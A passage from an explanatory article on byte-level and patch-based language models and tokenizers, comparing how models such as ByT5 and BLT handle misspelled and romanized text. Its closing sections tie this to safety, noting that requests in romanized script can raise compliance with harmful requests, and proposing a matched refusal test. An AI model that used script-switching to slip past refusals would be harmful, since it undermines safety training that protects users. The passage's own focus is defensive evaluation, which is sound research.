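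The Devanagari spelling shares no bytes with the Latin ones, because UTF-8 reserves values below 128 for basic Latin characters and builds all other characters from higher values. The two Latin spellings differ by one *a*, so a byte-level model receives nearly the same input for both, whereas a tokenizer may split them into quite different tokens, as the invented tokenizer did with *pani* and *paani*. Bytes should therefore help with informal spelling, but they don't link one script to another. The model still has to learn from its training data that 18 bytes of Devanagari and 7 bytes of Latin text spell the same word.

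Byte-level models learn such links well when they have suitable data. *A Systematic Benchmark of Machine Transliteration Models for the Tajik-Farsi Language Pair* (2026) tests programs that convert Tajik, written in Cyrillic, into Farsi, written in Arabic script, and back. The byte-level model ByT5-small did best in both directions, with chrF++ scores of 87.4 into Farsi and 80.1 into Tajik. The closely related mT5-small, which has an ordinary tokenizer, did worst among the neural networks. But these models trained on matching texts in both scripts, and ordinary pretraining data rarely includes such pairs for Hindi and its informal romanization.

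### From bytes to patches

Google's ByT5, from 2021, is an early language model that reads raw bytes. Its vocabulary has only 259 entries, including the 256 possible bytes, but its sequences are long. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş and colleagues counted 4.40 ByT5 tokens per English word and 7.72 per Farsi word, compared with 1.26 and 1.94 for Llama 3.2's tokenizer. When a sequence is four times as long, a model runs its layers on four times as many tokens, and full attention compares sixteen times as many pairs.

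Many newer designs group bytes into patches so that the largest part of the model runs once per patch instead of once per byte. The best-known example is the Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), which Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024) trained with up to 8 billion parameters.

BLT starts with a separate small language model, which reads the bytes and estimates how predictable each next byte is. The measure is entropy:

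H = −Σ p(b) × log₂ p(b)

The sum runs over all possible next bytes *b*. Suppose the small model gives *e* a probability of 95% after *namast* and one other byte 5%. The entropy is then about 0.29 bits. After the full word and a space, sixteen bytes might be equally likely, so the entropy would be 4 bits. BLT starts a new patch wherever the entropy exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 1 bit, the final *e* stays in the current patch and the next word starts a new one.

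A small encoder network then turns each byte into a list of numbers, adds more numbers for the groups of three to eight bytes that end at that byte, and combines the results into one state per patch. The large transformer processes these states, and a small decoder network uses its output to predict the individual bytes that come next.

Unusual spelling can still disrupt this process. *Namaste* contains five three-letter groups (*nam*, *ama*, *mas*, *ast* and *ste*), but *namste* shares only *nam* and *ste* with it, and no group of four or more letters. The bytes of an odd spelling may also be harder for the small model to predict, which would move the patch boundaries. Altıntaş and colleagues therefore describe such patches as a learned form of tokenization.

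Patches remove much of the extra computation that byte-level models need. With an average patch of 4.5 bytes, BLT averaged 61.1 on seven ordinary tasks, compared with 60.0 for a Llama 3 model trained with the same amount of computation. Pagnoni and colleagues estimate that patches of 8 bytes would nearly halve the computation needed to run the model. Generating text one byte at a time is still slow. In *Fast Byte Latent Transformer*, Kallini, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) generate several bytes per step instead, which they estimate can more than halve the memory traffic.

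H-Net, the architecture in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), learns where to place its boundaries together with the rest of the model, so it needs no separate small model to place them. *Byte Language Models* (2026) instead keeps every byte separate throughout the network.

### Converting an existing model

Training a competitive byte-level model from scratch is expensive, so some researchers convert existing models instead. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) converted the open model Olmo 3 7B in two stages. The first stage froze the main network and trained new byte-level parts to reproduce the original model's behavior, including where its tokenizer splits text. The second stage trained the whole model on 39.3 billion tokens, less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget.

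If the first stage worked perfectly, the new model would behave exactly like the old one. A copy of a safety-trained chatbot would refuse the same requests as the original in every script, so any improvement in refusals would have to come from later training.

Converted models can also inherit the original tokenizer's fragmentation. *The Right Byte First* (Kim, 2026) examined Bwen-8B, which was converted from Qwen3-8B in the same way. In 18 languages that the Qwen3 tokenizer splits very finely, Bwen kept at least 97% of the original splits. Across 17 languages in Brahmic scripts, the family that includes Devanagari, Bwen used 6.2 times as many patches per character as in English, close to the original tokenizer's ratio of 6.1.

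Even UTF-8 treats scripts unequally. In Devanagari, a vowel sign and a new consonant both begin with the byte E0, so a program that looks only one byte ahead can't tell whether the current written character continues or ends. Kim trained small boundary predictors on 17 languages with this kind of script. An encoding that puts the most informative byte first reduced their error rate from 8.76% to 0.06%, but Kim did not train a full language model with this encoding. Basic Latin letters take one byte each and don't have this problem, so a better encoding would mainly help with native script.

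In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) converted a much larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, without using patches. They cut its vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384 and continued training it, largely on Chinese. The table shows percent accuracy without step-by-step reasoning.

| Test | Original | Byte-level |
|---|---|---|
| School math (GSM8K) | 96.4 | 96.0 |
| Chinese exam questions (C-Eval) | 88.1 | 83.4 |
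| English spelling and word tasks (CUTE) | 75.2 | 84.0 |
| Giving the pinyin of a Chinese character | 98.0 | 91.5 |
| Choosing a character that sounds the same | 96.5 | 57.5 |

The model became better at handling letters but worse at connecting characters with their sounds. This is a discouraging sign for romanization, because pronunciation links a native spelling to a romanized one. The model also had to relearn links to meaning. Partway through training, it could not give the Chinese equivalent of any of 12 English technical terms, although it answered all 12 questions when they were in Chinese with the English term in parentheses. With more training, it translated all 12. The loss of pronunciation may likewise reflect too little training rather than a limit of byte-level models.

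On the same hardware, the converted model wrote Chinese at about a quarter of the original's speed. Zhang and colleagues did not test its refusals.

### Better with misspelling than with romanization

*TokSuite* offers the fairest comparison of input units because it has 14 matched models, one of which takes bytes as input, as ByT5 does. The table shows what share of its original accuracy each model lost on romanized and misspelled questions.

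| Tokenizer | Chinese in pinyin | Farsi in Latin letters | Misspelled English | Misspelled Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 (bytes) | 46% | 61% | 6% | 10% |
| TokenMonster | 58% | 46% | 10% | 4% |
| Gemma 2 | 52% | 40% | 18% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 57% | 12% | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 | 66% | 60% | 14% | 18% |
| Qwen 3 | 64% | 68% | 17% | 18% |
| Mean of all 14 | 60% | 55% | 14% | 22% |

Misspelling hurt ByT5, the byte-level model, less than most others, as the greeting example suggests it should. With romanized text, ByT5 did best of all 14 models on pinyin but worse than average on Farsi. It answered 78% of the Farsi questions correctly in the original script, and romanization reduced that accuracy by 61%, to about 30%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

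The comparison may be unfair to ByT5. Every model was trained on the same number of tokens, but ByT5's tokens are single bytes, so it was trained on only 100 GB of text, while the others had between 216 and 477 GB. Altıntaş and colleagues trained four models on equal amounts of text and found similar robustness, but ByT5 was not among them. The test is also small, with 40 basic questions per language, so differences of a few points mean little.

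More training can help as much as a different tokenizer. Across all the changes of script and keyboard, the *TokSuite* model with Qwen 3's tokenizer lost 36% of its accuracy, while Qwen's own 8-billion-parameter base model, which has the same tokenizer, lost 23%. That difference is as large as the range among the 14 tokenizers. Qwen's model is bigger, but size is probably not the main reason, because when Altıntaş and colleagues enlarged their Llama model from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, the loss fell only from 34% to 30%. These figures suggest that training matters as much as tokenizer design, at least for changes of script, although Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that tokenizer design matters more than size or training.

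Patch-based models have a mixed record with noisy text. Pagnoni and colleagues dropped letters, repeated letters and changed capitals in an English test of common sense. BLT's score fell from 80.6 to 64.3, while a Llama 3 model trained on a similar amount of text fell from 79.1 to 56.9. But Llama 3.1, trained on 16 times as much text, also scored 64.3 on the altered test. In *TokSuite*, a small released BLT model lost 23% of its accuracy on non-English text with typing errors and similar noise, compared with an average of 16% for 20 released models. These models differ in training data, so the tokenizer is only one possible explanation.

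Researchers can also calculate byte-level probabilities from an ordinary model without retraining it. Altıntaş and colleagues tried this with their Gemma 2 model. Altering the questions then reduced its accuracy by an average of 17%, instead of 26%, but its accuracy on the unaltered questions dropped from 86% to 65%. It would therefore answer roughly 54% of the altered questions correctly, down from 64%. The calculation also took several hours for 40 questions instead of a few minutes.

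### Changing the vocabulary

A developer can keep an ordinary tokenizer but give neglected scripts a larger share of its vocabulary. Gemma 4's tokenizer already treats the two scripts of Bangla about equally, yet Gemma's BLEU score fell by a third with romanized text in the translation test by Jawad and colleagues, so a balanced vocabulary isn't enough to remove the problem.

A larger vocabulary doesn't reliably help either. On dialect, old spellings, code-mixing and similar variations, the *TokSuite* model with ByT5's byte-level tokenizer lost 8% of its accuracy, while the small-, medium- and large-vocabulary groups each lost 12% or 13% on average. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that a large vocabulary may list *hello* and *Hello* as separate tokens, so the model has to learn that they mean the same thing. TokenMonster, which has 32,000 tokens, was built only from English text and limits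 the number of ways a word can be split. Its model was the most robust overall but had the lowest accuracy on unaltered questions.

Adding tokens for one language takes less work than building a new vocabulary. The developer gives each new token a starting list of numbers, such as the average of the lists for its old pieces, and then continues training so the model learns to use it. If *pani* becomes a token, the model no longer has to build the Hindi word from *pan* and *i*. But *paani* is still three tokens, and nothing in the input connects them with the new token.

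Covering the alternative spellings takes many entries. At the 4.2 spellings per word that Roark and colleagues collected for Urdu, 10,000 words would need 42,000 tokens. In a model as wide as Qwen3.8-27B, each token takes 5,120 numbers in the input table and as many in the output table:

42,000 × 5,120 × 2 ≈ 430 million parameters

That is under 2% of such a model but a large addition to a small one. If the developer adds the tokens after safety training, none of the refusal examples will have contained them, so the developer would need to repeat at least part of that training.

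Another option keeps the tokens, so sequences stay as short as before, but changes how the model represents them. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) describes building each token's input embedding from its bytes, so that tokens with similar spellings start with similar embeddings. Like full byte input, this might help the model relate *pani* to *paani*, but it doesn't link either spelling to पानी.

A more radical change would be to convert all text to a single script. *One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (2026) reports on encoders pretrained entirely on text that a program had romanized. In models for a single language, one romanization program lowered the average score by 1.3% and another by 0.5%, and models for Hindi and Arabic did as well as those trained on native script. If a chatbot converted every message to Latin letters, a request in Devanagari and its romanized version would reach the model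 in similar form, so safety training could cover both at once. Informal spelling would still be a problem. Encoders also don't write answers, so these results don't show whether the approach would work for a chatbot.

### Training on varied cuts

A developer can also train a model on several tokenizations of the same text. BPE-dropout (2020) randomly skips some merges during training. Subword regularization (2018) samples a segmentation each time, usually favoring the more probable ones.

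The invented tokenizer from the first section shows how this could help. It normally builds *pani* by joining *a* and *n*, then adding *p*. Suppose it skips each merge 10% of the time and never retries one it has skipped.

| Tokens for *pani* | How often |
|---|---|
| pan, i | 81% |
| p, an, i | 9% |
| pa, n, i | 9% |
| p, a, n, i | 1% |

The tokens for *paani* are *pa*, *an* and *i*. With the usual cuts, the two spellings share only *i*. With varied cuts, the tokens for *pani* sometimes include *an* or *pa* as well, so what the model learns about one spelling is more likely to carry over to the other. The sequences get somewhat longer during training, but the developer can return to the usual cuts afterwards, so running the model takes no more compute.

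Altıntaş and colleagues suggested investigating both methods but did not test them. The best reason to expect a benefit is that Ghosh and Jyothi measured damage when they gave models text split into tokens in unfamiliar ways. A developer could try the idea with little effort by varying the splits only during safety training. That might make refusals less dependent on particular tokens, though again it would not help models connect Latin letters with Devanagari.

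### A matched test of refusal

The case for using byte-level models to improve safety relies on results from ordinary tasks such as answering questions. Some classifiers detect toxic comments from characters or bytes, but they learn from labeled comments, so they can't show how a chatbot's refusals would carry over to another script.

*TokSuite* supplies most of the design for a proper test. A researcher could train one model on ordinary tokens, one on bytes and one on learned patches, keeping the architecture the same as far as possible and using the same documents in native script and in people's own romanization. Ideally the researcher would run the comparison twice, once with the same amount of text for each model and once with the same number of training steps, because the byte-level model needs more steps to get through the same text.

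All the models would then receive identical safety training, once without romanized examples and once with them. The test set would contain harmful and harmless requests in English, in native script, in careful romanization and in the spelling people actually use. It would measure understanding separately from refusal. For harmful requests that the models understand in both scripts, the benefit of bytes is

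benefit = (romanized − native compliance, token model) − (romanized − native compliance, byte model)

If romanization raised compliance from 44% to 53% in the token model and from 45% to 48% in the byte model, the benefit of using bytes would be 9 − 3 = 6 points. If the benefit appeared only with people's own spelling, that would mean bytes help with informal spelling but not with the change of script. The researcher would also have to check that the byte model wasn't refusing more harmless requests.

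Bits per byte, which Pant and colleagues used to compare models on romanized Nepali, would be a poor substitute for measuring behavior. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that it favors some tokenizers even before any training. An untrained model gives every token the same probability, so

bits per byte = tokens per byte × log₂(vocabulary size)

If a model gives every token equal probability, a vocabulary of 256 single-byte tokens yields 1 token per byte × 8 bits per token = 8 bits per byte. With 65,536 tokens that average four bytes each, the result is ¼ × 16 = 4 bits per byte. The second model looks twice as good, although neither has learned anything. Among 85 trained models with different tokenizers, Schaeffer and Koyejo found only weak correlations, the strongest being −0.30, between bits per byte and scores on four benchmarks.

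A cheaper first experiment could give the same safety training to Qwen3-8B-Base and its byte-level conversion, Bwen-8B, which are both public, and compare them on BanglaShield's paired prompts. However, Bwen splits text in so many of the same places as the old tokenizer that finding no difference would be little evidence about byte-level models that learn their own boundaries.
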